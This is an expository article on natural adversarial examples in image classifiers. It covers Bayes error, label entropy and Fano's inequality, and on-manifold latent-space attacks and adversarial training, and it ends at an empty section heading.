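# Natural adversarial examples: misclassified natural images and whether a fixed classifier can avoid them

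## Natural images, small changes and two meanings of "natural adversarial example"

A natural adversarial example is a realistic image that an image classifier gets wrong, although it is very close to an image the classifier gets right. An image classifier is a program that takes a picture, represented as an array of pixel values, and returns a label such as "cat" or "7". Most modern classifiers are neural networks, which learn the task from large numbers of labelled pictures. In *Prior Networks for Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, Malinin and Gales (2018) claimed that no classifier can avoid all such errors. Other researchers trace them to incomplete learning, or to the geometry of spaces with very many dimensions. The disagreement is partly about facts and partly about what "error" means.

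The idea grew out of work on ordinary adversarial examples, which nobody would call natural. Several groups discovered independently in 2013, as Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021), in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, recount, that a tiny and deliberately chosen change to the pixels can flip a network's label. A common recipe starts from a correctly labelled image $x$ with label $y$. The attacker computes how the network's loss (a number measuring how badly its output fits the correct label) responds to a change in each pixel, nudges the pixels in the direction that raises the loss, trims the total change so that no pixel has moved by more than a limit $\epsilon$, and repeats until the label flips. In symbols, the attacker looks for a change $\delta$ that solves

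$$\max_{\delta}\ \mathcal{L}(f(x+\delta),\,y)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon .$$

The resulting $\delta$ looks like random noise.

A person with a pen could have made some of the changes that fool digit classifiers. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, fooled classifiers by removing the tail of a handwritten "8" and, in pictures of clothing, the collar of a pullover. Zhao, Dua and Singh (2017), in *Generating Natural Adversarial Examples*, dimmed the vertical stroke of a "5", after which LeNet, an early neural network with 98.71% accuracy on test digits, returned "3". They also changed another classifier's answer from "church" to "tower" by sharpening roofs and narrowing buildings, but that classifier was right on only 71.3% of test images, so its mistakes are less surprising than LeNet's.

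### The data manifold and the space around it

A grey image of 28 by 28 pixels is a list of 784 numbers, or a point in a 784-dimensional space. Almost all of that space is noise, since pixels drawn uniformly at random hardly ever make a meaningful picture, as *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning* (2021) notes. The realistic images also don't form a flat region. *The Mathematical Foundations of Manifold Learning* (2020) points out that the pixel-by-pixel average of two natural images is not itself a natural image. The images that the data source can produce are therefore usually pictured as a thin, curved, lower-dimensional set inside the space of all pixel arrays, called the data manifold. A change to one of these images is on-manifold if the source could also have produced the result, and off-manifold otherwise.

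"Lower-dimensional" means that there are few independent ways to alter an image and keep it realistic. For example, Stutz and colleagues built a synthetic dataset from the letters A to J in 1,000 fonts, which a program shifts, shears, scales and rotates at random. Six numbers describe the transformation, and together with the choice of letter and font they determine all 784 pixels. Variables like these, from which a process or model generates images, are called latent variables, and the space they span is the latent space. A small step in this latent space always produces another image of a letter, because the program draws only letters. The same step may change many pixels, since even a slight rotation moves every edge in the picture. Two images can therefore be close in latent space without being especially close pixel by pixel.

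Nobody has such a program for real photographs or handwriting, so researchers train a generative model as a substitute. Zhao and colleagues trained one network to turn random lists of 64 numbers into handwritten digits and another to recover a list from a given digit. To find an adversarial example for a digit, they computed its list, sampled nearby lists, generated the corresponding digits and checked the classifier's label for each. They widened the search until some label changed, then kept the example whose list was nearest to the original. The method needs no access to the inside of the classifier, but it depends on how good the generative model is. Stutz and colleagues, who used a related technique, acknowledge that some of their images fell outside the true manifold, including an irregular letter "A". Claims that real images are "on-manifold" nearly always refer to an approximation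 of the manifold.

Ordinary adversarial examples behave differently. On the synthetic letters, where the manifold is known exactly, Stutz and colleagues took each noisy adversarial image and looked for the nearest image their program could draw with the same letter and font. This was almost always the original test image, so the noise had moved the image almost perpendicular to the manifold.

*Dimension-independent rates for structured neural density estimation* (2024) reports an estimate of between 25 and 40 dimensions for the manifold of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. A colour photograph at 224 by 224 pixels, a usual input size for ImageNet classifiers, has 150,528 pixel values. The manifold picture is still an idealisation. *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning* calls it controversial, but repeats the argument that it holds at least approximately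 for images. *Verifying the Union of Manifolds Hypothesis for Image Data* (Brown, 2022) found that common image datasets lie on several disconnected pieces with different dimensions. If two classes lay on separate pieces, there would be no realistic images between them, and no realistic image would leave the right label in doubt.

### Labels that the image does not settle

A fixed classifier is a function that gives every image a label, always the same label for the same image, and never abstains. *Algorithms and Hardness for Estimating Statistical Similarity* (2025) defines a two-label classifier as a deterministic function $g: X\to\{0,1\}$. A neural network usually computes a score for each label, and picking the label with the highest score makes it a fixed classifier. The definition excludes systems that may answer "not sure", which can avoid some errors by abstaining. Most of Malinin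 and Gales's paper is about such a system, which flags suspicious inputs.

Suppose now that the data source produces the same image many times over. The label need not be the same each time: one writer's hasty "4" can match another writer's "9" pixel for pixel. The true posterior is the probability of each label given the image, under the distribution that produces the data:

$$p(c\mid x)=P(Y=c\mid X=x).$$

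The word "true" separates it from the network's scores, which are at best estimates of it. The Bayes classifier is the rule that always picks the label with the highest true posterior,

$$h^*(x)=\arg\max_c\, p(c\mid x),$$

and no other classifier has a lower error rate. It is an ideal, since computing it takes full knowledge of the distribution, as Theisen, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating State-of-the-Art Classification Models Against Bayes Optimality*, emphasise. Its error rate is the Bayes error, which Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimization*, write as

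$$\text{Bayes error}=\mathbb{E}_x\!\left[\,1-\max_c\, p(c\mid x)\right].$$

The term in brackets is the chance that the best guess for one image is wrong, and the expectation averages it over all images from the source. Suppose 90% of the images have an unambiguous label, and the other 10% are scrawls that are "4" with probability 0.7 and "9" with probability 0.3. The best guess for a scrawl is "4", which is wrong 30% of the time, so the Bayes error is $0.1\times0.3=0.03$, and no amount of training can bring a classifier's error rate on this source below 3%.

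The Bayes error depends on how much the classes overlap, as *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (2024) explains. Theisen and colleagues give a formula for the simplest case, in which two classes are equally common and their images scatter around their centres in identical bell curves. The Bayes error is then about 16% when the centres are two standard deviations apart, about 2% at four, and roughly 0.1% at six. A good part of the dispute depends on whether the classes in real image collections are closer to the 16% case or the 0.1% case, which is an empirical question.

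The Bayes error depends on the input. A sharper camera might distinguish two objects that look identical in a blurred picture, which would lower the Bayes error. Rewriting the same pixels in another form does not help, since Theisen and colleagues prove that no invertible transformation of the input changes the Bayes error. The Bayes error also does not measure how easy the best rule is to learn. Theisen and colleagues separate difficulty that comes from the distribution itself from difficulty that comes from having too few examples, and a model trained on a limited sample may have an error rate well above the Bayes error.

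The true posterior also defines the true class boundary, which is the set of images at which the two highest true posteriors are equal. The model's decision boundary is the set of images at which the trained classifier switches from one label to another. The two boundaries can differ greatly. The decision boundary extends through all of pixel space, including regions where training never tests it, and Shamir and colleagues argue that this is why a network's "guacamole" region can come so close to a photograph of a cat. The true class boundary exists only on the manifold, because the source never produces images off it and those images therefore have no label frequencies.

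Along a path on the manifold from a clear "5" to a clear "6", the probability that the writer meant a "5" falls until the two digits are equally likely at the true class boundary. If the model switches to "6" slightly before that boundary, "5" is still the better answer for the images in between. Just past the boundary, "6" is the best guess, but some of the writers meant a "5", so even the Bayes classifier gets their images wrong. Both kinds of mistake lie near images that the model classifies correctly, but a better model would avoid only the first kind.

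### Two uses of the phrase

In 2017, Zhao and colleagues used "natural adversarial example" for the neighbours they found by searching in latent space. A year later, Malinin and Gales used "natural adversarial attacks" for something very similar, a natural image that lies within a small region around the original but gets a different label from the model. The new label is wrong if the neighbour still belongs to the original class, but it may be right if the neighbour belongs to another class, and then calling it an error would be odd.

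*Natural Adversarial Examples* (Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) used the phrase differently, to mean real, unmodified photographs that models get wrong. Its test set, ImageNet-A, consists of clear photographs that a widely used network, ResNet-50, had misclassified. This definition doesn't involve comparing an image with a neighbouring one. The usage has lasted, and *NatADiff* (Collins, French and colleagues, 2025) treats "natural adversarial samples" as another name for test-time errors. It defines them as the natural images $x$ for which $f(x)\neq\mathcal{O}(x)$, where $\mathcal{O}$ is an oracle, a "perfect" human who assigns each image one label. This settles part of the dispute in advance, because if the oracle's single label is the truth for every image, the highest true posterior is always 1, the Bayes error is zero, and overlapping labels cannot cause any mistake.

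Some images fit both descriptions. Hendrycks and colleagues report that a classifier's label for a swimming alligator changed erratically from one frame to the next, and that it labelled other pictures of the animal "cliff", "lynx" and "fox squirrel". Neighbouring frames of the same scene are about as close to each other as natural images can be. If the classifier is right on one frame and wrong on the next, the misclassified frame is also a natural adversarial example in Malinin and Gales's sense.

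From here on, "natural adversarial example" means an on-manifold image, close to a correctly classified one, that the classifier gets wrong, with the meaning of "wrong" left open for now. The photographs in ImageNet-A and similar test sets are called "adversarially filtered photographs". They complement neighbours found in latent space, which test the claim about closeness directly but depend on a generative model for their realism. The photographs are certainly realistic, but usually come without a correctly classified neighbour. Hendrycks and colleagues also picked classes for which a mistake would be egregious, such as taking a Persian cat for a candle rather than one breed of terrier for another. Ambiguous labels are therefore unlikely to explain the failures.

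There are three competing explanations of natural adversarial examples. According to Malinin and Gales, labels overlap in the data itself, which limits how well any model can do, so some of these errors will always remain near the boundaries between classes. Stutz and colleagues regard them as ordinary failures to generalise from the training images, and say these failures become rarer as the classifier learns more. The geometric explanation is that in a space of many dimensions, a classifier with a very low error rate can still have an error close to nearly every image it classifies correctly.

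## The case that overlapping labels make some errors unavoidable

Malinin and Gales argue in only a few sentences of their paper that no classifier can avoid natural adversarial examples. In one of those sentences, they treat entropy, a measure of uncertainty, as an error rate. A corrected version of the argument holds, but its conclusion is weaker.

### The argument from the manifold

Malinin and Gales treat a dataset as a sample from one particular distribution on the data manifold. Their main example is CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes. CIFAR-100, a similar set with a hundred other classes, is a sample from a different distribution on the same manifold. A network trained on CIFAR-10 divides the manifold into regions with different labels. Malinin and Gales hold that any errors it makes must lie along the boundaries between these regions.

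The model's decision boundary may be much closer to an image in directions off the manifold than along it. An image can therefore be safe from every small on-manifold change and still be easy to attack with pixel noise. Malinin and Gales want to detect such attacks by training the network to output high uncertainty for off-manifold inputs.

An on-manifold change is much harder to detect because the result is an ordinary natural image. The nearby image may still belong to the original class, in which case the model misclassifies it, or it may belong to a different class. Malinin and Gales conclude that nobody can prevent either kind of on-manifold attack, because one cannot improve on the model's error rate, which is "lower-bounded by the entropy in the training data distribution". They also expect these attacks to lie near the boundaries between classes.

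When the neighbour belongs to a different class, the conclusion doesn't depend on entropy. Suppose that the "5"s and "6"s form one connected piece of the manifold and that every image on it has an unambiguous label. Any classifier that uses both labels there has to switch between them somewhere, so it will give different labels to some almost identical images. A perfect classifier would switch in exactly the right place and make no errors, but it would still have "natural adversarial attacks" in Malinin and Gales's sense, which only requires that the model predict a different label for the neighbour. These attacks are unavoidable, but avoiding them wouldn't be desirable. (If the two digits lie on separate pieces of the manifold, even this conclusion fails.) Malinin and Gales rely on the sentence about entropy for the more serious claim that some actual errors are unavoidable.

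### The floor that applies to every classifier

Taken literally, the statement that nobody can do better than the model's error rate is close to a tautology. It leaves open whether a different model would make fewer errors. The argument has to rest on the Bayes error instead, which is the lowest error rate any model can achieve.

The proof is short. A fixed classifier $f$ that answers $c$ for the image $x$ is wrong with probability $1-p(c\mid x)$. No choice of $c$ makes this smaller than $1-\max_c p(c\mid x)$, so averaging over all images from the source gives

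$$P(f(X)\neq Y)=\mathbb{E}_x\big[1-p(f(x)\mid x)\big]\ \ge\ \mathbb{E}_x\big[1-\max_c p(c\mid x)\big].$$

The right-hand side is the Bayes error. The proof does not depend on the size of the network, the training method or the amount of training data. If a non-negligible share of the images have uncertain labels, the Bayes error is positive and every fixed classifier makes some errors. *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* gives the example of a photograph that looks like a cat but could equally be the back of a dog. One would have to know how the photograph was taken to tell which it is.

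This repairs the argument without entropy. Malinin and Gales probably used entropy because it sets a lower bound on a different quantity, the loss that networks minimise in training.

### What label entropy bounds

The entropy of a label measures how uncertain it is. For one image it is

$$H(Y\mid X=x)=-\sum_c p(c\mid x)\log p(c\mid x),$$

which is zero when one label is certain and largest when all labels are equally likely. With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit, and an even choice between two labels has an entropy of exactly one bit. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits. The average of this quantity over all images from the source is the label entropy, $H(Y\mid X)$.

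A neural network doesn't usually output a bare label. It outputs a probability $q(c\mid x)$ for each label, and the usual training loss, called log loss or cross-entropy, is $-\ln q(y\mid x)$, where $y$ is the label that came with the image. The loss is small when the network gave that label a high probability. In an appendix, Malinin and Gales work out the expected log loss under the true distribution. Adding and subtracting $\ln p(c\mid x)$ inside the sum splits it into two parts:

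$$\mathbb{E}\big[-\ln q(Y\mid X)\big]=\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\underbrace{\sum_c p(c\mid x)\ln\frac{p(c\mid x)}{q(c\mid x)}}_{\text{KL divergence}}\Big]+\underbrace{H(Y\mid X)}_{\text{label entropy}} .$$

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the network's probabilities are from the true posterior. It is zero when the two agree and positive otherwise. Malinin and Gales call it the reducible loss, since better training can shrink it, and they call the label entropy the irreducible loss. A network's expected log loss is at least $H(Y\mid X)$, and it equals that value only if the network reports the true posterior for almost every image.

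This explains how a network can learn about ambiguity from data in which each image has just one label. Similar scrawls are labeled "4" in some cases and "9" in others, and the network does best on average by giving each label a probability equal to its true share. In *Reverse KL-Divergence Training of Prior Networks*, a follow-up to the first paper, Malinin and Gales (2019) repeat the derivation and describe class overlap as the equivalent of noise in classification.

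The floor applies to new images from the source, not to the training set. A typical training set contains each image once, with one label, so the label entropy computed from those examples alone is zero. A large enough network can bring its training loss close to zero by memorising them. "The entropy in the training data distribution" therefore has to mean the entropy of the distribution the examples were drawn from, which is also how the appendix uses the term.

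The phrase is also ambiguous because the distribution has several entropies, and only $H(Y\mid X)$, the entropy of the label given the image, concerns overlap. $H(X)$ measures how varied the images are. A source that produces a million different pictures with equal frequency has an $H(X)$ of about 20 bits. If each picture's label is certain, then $H(Y\mid X)=0$, the Bayes error is zero, and a perfect classifier exists. A source that produces only one picture, and labels it by tossing a coin, has $H(X)=0$ and a Bayes error of 50%. $H(Y)$, the entropy of the labels ignoring the images, doesn't measure overlap either. For ten equally common classes it is about 3.3 bits, whether the classes are easy to tell apart or indistinguishable.

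Even with the right entropy, the claim that it bounds the error rate from below is false. The ambiguous handwriting example shows this if the source contains only "4"s and "9"s. As before, 90% of the images are clear, and the other 10% are scrawls that are "4" with probability 0.7. The entropy of a scrawl's label is 0.61 nats, so the label entropy of the whole source is about 0.061 nats, or 0.088 bits. If this were a lower bound on the error rate, every classifier would be wrong at least 6.1% of the time, or 8.8% using bits. But the Bayes classifier is wrong on only 3% of images. The dependence on units is also a sign that the literal claim is wrong, since an error rate has no units.

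A network can also have the lowest possible error rate and a log loss far above the minimum. Suppose a network gives the more likely label a probability of 0.6 for every image in this source, whether clear or scrawled. It picks the same labels as the Bayes classifier, so its error rate is also 3%. Its expected log loss is about 0.52 nats, more than eight times the minimum, and all of the excess comes from its underconfidence.

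### From label entropy to error rate

The two quantities are nonetheless related, and information theorists worked out the relationship long before anyone attacked a neural network. They wanted it for a practical purpose, which was to bound the lowest possible error probability. As Sason and Verdú (2017) point out in *Arimoto-Rényi Conditional Entropy and Bayesian M-ary Hypothesis Testing*, this probability can rarely be computed directly, and the best bounds on it come from information theory.

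The lower bound is Fano's inequality, which Robert Fano proposed in 1952. Let $P$ be the probability that a classifier's answer is wrong, let $K$ be the number of classes, and let $h(P)=-P\log_2P-(1-P)\log_2(1-P)$ be the entropy, in bits, of an event with probability $P$. Then

$$H(Y\mid X)\ \le\ h(P)+P\log_2(K-1).$$

The proof in *Quantum information theory* introduces an extra variable that records whether the guess is wrong. This variable can be pictured as a message from a helper to a person who has seen the image and the classifier's answer and wants to learn the true label. The helper first tells the person whether the answer is right, and on average this message contains at most $h(P)$ bits of information. If the answer is right, the person now knows the label. If it is wrong, which happens a fraction $P$ of the time, the label is one of the $K-1$ others, and naming it takes at most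 $\log_2(K-1)$ bits. The helper's messages always determine the label, so together they contain at least the information the person was missing at the start, which is $H(Y\mid X)$.

A large label entropy on the left therefore forces $P$ to be large. The inequality holds for every way of guessing. *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation* (2019) notes that this includes random guesses, so a classifier cannot get below the minimum error rate by randomizing its answers on difficult images. The smallest $P$ that satisfies the inequality has no simple formula, but it is easy to find numerically. With two classes, the second term is zero because $\log_2 1=0$, and a label entropy of half a bit means an error rate of at least 11%. With ten classes, the same entropy guarantees an error rate of only about 5.8%, since each error can then account for more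 of the uncertainty.

The bound in the other direction applies only to the Bayes classifier, as a bad classifier can be wrong as often as it likes. Hellman and Raviv (1970), in *Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound*, proved that

$$P_{\text{Bayes}}\ \le\ \tfrac12\,H(Y\mid X)\quad\text{(in bits)}.$$

For two classes, the proof uses only the shape of the entropy curve. If one label has probability $p$, the best guess is wrong with probability $\min(p,1-p)$. Plotted against $p$, this error rises in a straight line from 0 to $\tfrac12$ and falls in a straight line back to 0. Half the entropy, $\tfrac12h(p)$, equals the error at both ends and at the peak, and arches above it everywhere else. Because this inequality holds for each image, it also holds on average. Hellman and Raviv extended the result to any finite number of classes by induction, merging two labels into one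 and applying the two-class result to the merged pair.

Others had found the bound earlier. Sason and Verdú also credit Baladová, and Chu and Chueh. Hu and Xing (2013) write in *A New Approach of Deriving Bounds between Entropy and Error* that there is no general agreement on who was first, though some researchers name Kovalevskij, who published an upper bound in 1965.

The upper bound shows that Malinin and Gales's sentence, read literally, gets the relation backwards. The label entropy is at least twice the Bayes error when measured in bits, and at least 1.39 times the Bayes error when measured in nats, so the Bayes error is always below the label entropy unless both are zero. Together, though, the two bounds support what Malinin and Gales presumably meant, that some errors are unavoidable exactly when the label entropy is positive. Fano's inequality implies that every classifier has a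 positive error rate if the label entropy is positive, and Hellman and Raviv's implies that the Bayes error is zero if the label entropy is zero.

Hellman and Raviv's upper bound, half the conditional entropy, becomes useless when there are many classes and a lot of uncertainty. Santhi and Vardy, in *On an Improvement over Rényi's Equivocation Bound*, consider equally likely labels. For ten such labels, half the entropy is 1.66, which doesn't limit the error rate because no probability can exceed 1. They propose $1-2^{-H(Y\mid X)}$ instead, which gives 0.9, the exact error rate of a blind guess. For two classes, Hellman and Raviv's bound is tighter.

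*Relations Between Entropy and Error Probability* (Feder and Merhav, 1994) derives the exact region of possible pairs of label entropy and Bayes error for any number of classes. Fano's inequality gives one edge of the region. The other edge is a chain of straight segments, which coincides with Hellman and Raviv's line when the label entropy is at most one bit. Every point on both edges is attained by some source. Two sources with equal label entropy can therefore have quite different Bayes errors, and narrowing the range requires further facts about the source.

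### An example with two bell curves

Suppose that one number $x$ captures everything relevant about an image, and that there are two equally common classes, "minus" and "plus". In both classes $x$ follows a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, but the mean is $-1$ in class minus and $+1$ in class plus. The means are two standard deviations apart, so the formula from Theisen and colleagues gives a lowest possible error rate of about 16%.

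The true posterior follows from Bayes' rule. The two classes are equally common, so the probability of plus is the height of its curve divided by the sum of both heights, which simplifies to

$$p(+\mid x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-2x}} .$$

The true class boundary is at $x=0$, and the Bayes classifier answers "plus" for every positive $x$ and "minus" for every negative one. It gets a plus image wrong when $x$ falls more than one standard deviation below its mean, which happens with probability 0.1587. By symmetry the same is true of minus images, so the Bayes error is 15.9%. The uncertainty is greatest at the boundary and fades quickly on both sides:

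| Value of $x$ | Probability of "plus" | Chance that the best guess is wrong | Entropy of the label (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 73.1% | 26.9% | 0.84 |
| 1 | 88.1% | 11.9% | 0.53 |
| 2 | 98.2% | 1.8% | 0.13 |
| 3 | 99.8% | 0.2% | 0.02 |

Averaging the last column over all images by numerical integration gives a label entropy of 0.514 bits, or 0.356 nats. Taken literally, the entropy claim would imply an error rate of at least 51% using bits or 36% using nats, but a rule that only looks at the sign of $x$ has a much lower error rate than either. Fano's inequality reduces to $h(P)\ge0.514$, so every classifier is wrong at least 11.5% of the time. Hellman and Raviv's bound shows that the Bayes error is at most 25.7%. Its true value is 15.9%, which lies between the two bounds.

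Two sources with the same label entropy as the bell curves illustrate the extremes. At the lower extreme, every image has one label with a probability of 88.5% and another with 11.5%. At the upper extreme, two labels are equally likely for 51.4% of the images, and the Bayes classifier gets half of those images wrong. The labels of the remaining images are certain.

The example also separates avoidable from unavoidable errors. Suppose a trained model's decision boundary is at $x=0.5$ instead of 0. It misclassifies 30.9% of the plus images and 6.7% of the minus images, for an average error rate of 18.8%. More training could remove 2.9 percentage points by moving the boundary to 0, but the other 15.9 points would remain however many examples were used.

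### From an average error to a particular image

Malinin and Gales draw conclusions about natural adversarial examples from the floor. The floor is an average over the source, but a natural adversarial example is a particular image with a particular neighbour. They don't comment on this inference, and it isn't valid in general.

In the source at the lower extreme, every image is "plus" with probability 88.5%, regardless of what it shows. The Bayes classifier labels every image "plus" and is wrong on 11.5% of them, and no other classifier can do better. Because the Bayes classifier has no decision boundary here, no image has a neighbour with a different predicted label. This source therefore has unavoidable errors but no natural adversarial attacks in Malinin and Gales's sense. The case is artificial, but a milder form of it is fairly common. If the people who label a dataset occasionally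 click the wrong button, some of the resulting "errors" will fall on clear images, far from any boundary. Malinin and Gales count noise in the data, along with class overlap, as a source of irreducible uncertainty. So a positive label entropy is not enough to establish their other claim, that the unavoidable errors lie near the boundaries between classes. That claim depends on how the uncertainty is distributed over the images.

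The argument works better for the two bell curves, because there the uncertainty about the label is concentrated around the boundary. Suppose that two images count as neighbours if their values of $x$ differ by less than 0.1. About 4.8% of images then have a neighbour on the other side of the Bayes classifier's boundary. The classifier is right on slightly more than half of these images (2.5% of the total) and wrong on the rest (2.3%). Natural adversarial examples therefore exist here, and any classifier that uses both labels will have some. But for the other 95% of images, the classifier gives every neighbour the same label as the image itself. Small on-manifold changes cannot alter the classifier's label for an image at $x=2$, even though the source as a whole has a Bayes error of almost 16%. The argument gives no reason to think that a given image, or even a typical one, has a misclassified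 neighbour.

The lowest possible failure rate is higher if a classifier must label an image correctly and also give all its neighbours the same label. For the bell curves, with neighbours again within 0.1, it rises to 18.4%. This is the original 15.9% plus the 2.5% of images that the classifier gets right but that have a neighbour across the boundary. *How Does Bayes Error Limit Probabilistic Robust Accuracy* (2024) describes the same effect in general terms, as a second source of irreducible error that arises when each prediction must be consistent with its neighbours. This requirement is questionable near a true class boundary, since the neighbour may really belong to the other class.

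The argument also doesn't establish how high the floor is. It would be equally valid for a source with a Bayes error of 15% and for one with a Bayes error of one in a million, where it would have almost no practical importance. The performance of existing models gives only an upper bound on the floor. If a model has an error rate of 8%, the Bayes error is at most 8%. Similarly, a model's expected log loss is an upper bound on the label entropy, because it equals that entropy plus a KL divergence, which is never negative. A high error or loss may be due to overlapping labels or to a poor model.

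Malinin and Gales's results show that their networks had room to improve. In the 2019 paper, a standard network had an error rate of 8.0% on CIFAR-10, and averaging the outputs of five such networks reduced it to 6.6%. The rate fell from 30.4% to 26.9% on CIFAR-100, and from 41.7% to 36.9% on TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs with more varied classes. The group of five is also a fixed classifier, so overlapping labels impose the same minimum error rate on it. At least 1.4 of the single network's 8.0 percentage points of error on CIFAR-10 therefore came from imperfect learning rather than overlapping labels, and the true figure could be as high as 8.0.

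## The case that on-manifold errors are failures of learning

Stutz and colleagues use the same manifold picture as Malinin and Gales but reach almost the opposite conclusion. If the data source could have produced a misclassified image, that image could also have appeared in the test set, where it would have counted as an ordinary mistake. On this view, an on-manifold adversarial example is a generalisation error that an attacker searched for, and anything that lowers the test error should make such examples rarer. In *Supplementary Material for Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele count a changed image as an adversarial example only if its original label is still the most probable one. The Bayes classifier then has no on-manifold adversarial examples, because it always picks the most probable label. Any that a trained network has must come from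 the difference between the network and the Bayes classifier, which learning can reduce.

### Searching the latent space for errors

The search works like the pixel attack, but it changes latent variables instead of pixels. An encoder turns the image $x$ into a list of latent variables $z$, and a decoder turns such lists back into images. The attacker looks for a change $\zeta$ that solves

$$\max_{\zeta}\ \mathcal{L}\big(f(\mathrm{dec}(z+\zeta)),\,y\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|\zeta\|_\infty\le 0.3 .$$

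The attack follows the gradient back through the classifier and the decoder, and stops when the label changes or after 40 steps. Zhao and colleagues used random sampling, which could more easily miss an error that a gradient would lead to.

For FONTS, a dataset of synthetic letters, the decoder can be the drawing program itself. The program draws each letter in each font in 112 random variants, which makes 1.12 million images. Stutz and colleagues removed unreadable fonts by hand. The search can turn, shift or stretch a letter but can't swap it for another, so the letter the program drew is always known. The labels may still overlap slightly, because the program turns letters by up to 90 degrees and an "I" with serifs on its side looks much like an "H".

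The other datasets are EMNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (small grey pictures of clothing) and CelebA (celebrity faces labelled male or female). For these, Stutz and colleagues trained a generative model called a VAE-GAN. Its encoder and decoder learn to reproduce each image pixel by pixel, while a third network learns to distinguish decoded images from real ones, which pushes the decoder towards realistic pictures. Training also pushes the latent variables towards a bell curve with standard deviation 1, so the limit of 0.3 is about a third of a standard deviation per variable.

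They trained a separate VAE-GAN for each class. A decoder trained only on "5"s should turn every nearby list into another "5", so nobody has to check whether the label still applies. But the search never moves from the "5"s towards the "6"s, so it largely misses the region where Malinin and Gales expect the unavoidable errors. It can still produce a sloppy "5" that most people would read as a "6", because the training data include some. Answering "6" then counts as an error, even though the Bayes classifier would also answer "6".

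### What happens with more training images

Stutz and colleagues trained networks on between 250 and 40,000 images and attacked each network. On-manifold attacks succeeded less often against networks with lower test error. Ordinary pixel attacks succeeded about equally often whatever the test error, unless the training had included such attacks. Against simple fully connected networks, they succeeded almost 100% of the time. Two more modern designs, ResNet and VGG, showed the same contrast between on-manifold and pixel attacks. The contrast was weaker when the researchers computed attacks on one network and tried them on another, because few of those attacks succeeded.

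The success rate of on-manifold attacks tends to rise with test error, but it can be much higher. One version of the attack limits the total length of the latent change. Its plotted success rates reach roughly 40% on FONTS, 10% on Fashion-MNIST and 3% on EMNIST, and on FONTS and EMNIST they rise almost in a straight line with test error. Another version, which follows a method by Carlini and Wagner, penalises large changes instead of setting a fixed limit. It succeeds on roughly 50 to 70% of images in all three datasets, even though test error on EMNIST is only a few percent.

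The gap arises because the test error is the chance that the network misclassifies a single image, whereas an attack succeeds if the network misclassifies any image in a neighbourhood. Suppose a network gets 1% of images wrong and an attacker can try 100 unrelated images. At least one will fool the network 63% of the time. Neighbouring images are closely related, so the real figure would be lower, but it still grows with the size of the neighbourhood.

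*On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification* (2025) describes both ends of this range for a simplified problem with straight boundaries, considering only attacks that leave the true label unchanged. The error rate under attack approaches the ordinary test error as the permitted change shrinks to zero, and reaches 100% as the change grows without limit. It reaches 100% because the learned boundary is slightly tilted against the true one, so a long enough step can take any image into the wedge between them. On-manifold robustness is therefore exactly equivalent to generalisation only for vanishingly small changes. For larger ones, a low test error doesn't guarantee that most images are safe.

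### Why pixel attacks behave differently

Stutz and colleagues also have an explanation for why pixel attacks leave the manifold almost at right angles. Suppose that training has brought the expected loss $g$ close to zero everywhere on the manifold near $x$. Then $g$ stays constant along every direction $t$ that remains on the manifold, so

$$\langle \nabla g(x),\,t\rangle=0 .$$

The gradient is perpendicular to the manifold, so an attack that follows the gradient will leave the manifold immediately. From more training images, the network learns about the manifold but very little about the space around it, which would explain why pixel attacks don't become harder.

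The derivation assumes that the loss is the same everywhere nearby. Where the network still makes on-manifold errors, the loss varies along the manifold and the gradient can point partly along it. The argument explains why pixel attacks usually miss on-manifold errors, but it doesn't show that none exist.

For images of handwriting and clothing, Stutz and colleagues approximated the manifold near each image by a flat patch through 50 similar images. Images altered by pixel attacks were clearly further from the patch than unmodified test images. Images found by the latent-space search were much closer to it, and with a good VAE-GAN they were hard to distinguish from test images.

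*Adversarial Vulnerability due to On-Manifold Inseparability* (Haldar, Xing and colleagues, 2024) argues that better learning could also help against ordinary attacks. Its example is a classifier that separates birds from insects. Wing length varies a lot and separates most of the animals, but some large insects have longer wings than a hummingbird, and only the beak tells them apart. Gradient descent, the usual training method, has to take steps small enough for the feature that varies most. Those steps are much too small for a feature like the beak, so the network learns about wings quickly and about beaks slowly. In a simulation, a network reached 100% training and test accuracy after 100 passes through the data, but its decision boundary kept becoming more robust long after that.

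Wing lengths overlap in this example, but the whole picture leaves no doubt about the label, so the Bayes error is zero, unlike in the kind of overlap that Malinin and Gales have in mind. The apparent ambiguity arises because the network hasn't fully learned to use a feature. Haldar and colleagues report large gains in robustness from longer training and from optimisers that correct for the difference in scale. The gains were smaller with batch normalisation, a common technique that rescales the signals inside a network. At least some of the networks in Stutz and colleagues' experiments used it, which may be one reason more data did so little against pixel attacks.

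### Training on the errors

If on-manifold adversarial examples are generalisation errors, a network should improve when it trains on them. Stutz and colleagues replaced half of the training images with variants found by searching the latent space for errors by the current network, and kept the original labels. This on-manifold adversarial training lowered the test error. Random latent changes did not help, so the benefit comes from finding images that the network gets wrong rather than from added variety. Training on pixel attacks made networks more resistant to pixel noise but made the task harder, because the networks had to learn about directions that lead off the manifold.

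The method only works if the labels remain correct. Stutz and colleagues repeated the experiment with one VAE-GAN for all classes, so the search could cross from one digit to another. They reduced the limit on latent changes to 0.1, but some digits still turned into different digits. Training on these images with their original labels slightly raised the test error on FONTS and EMNIST compared with normal training. On-manifold adversarial training is therefore unreliable near the true class boundary, where the attack can change an image's correct label. The on-manifold success rate still rose and fell with the test error, although the classifier was right in some of the cases counted as successes.

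### A study with stronger on-manifold attacks

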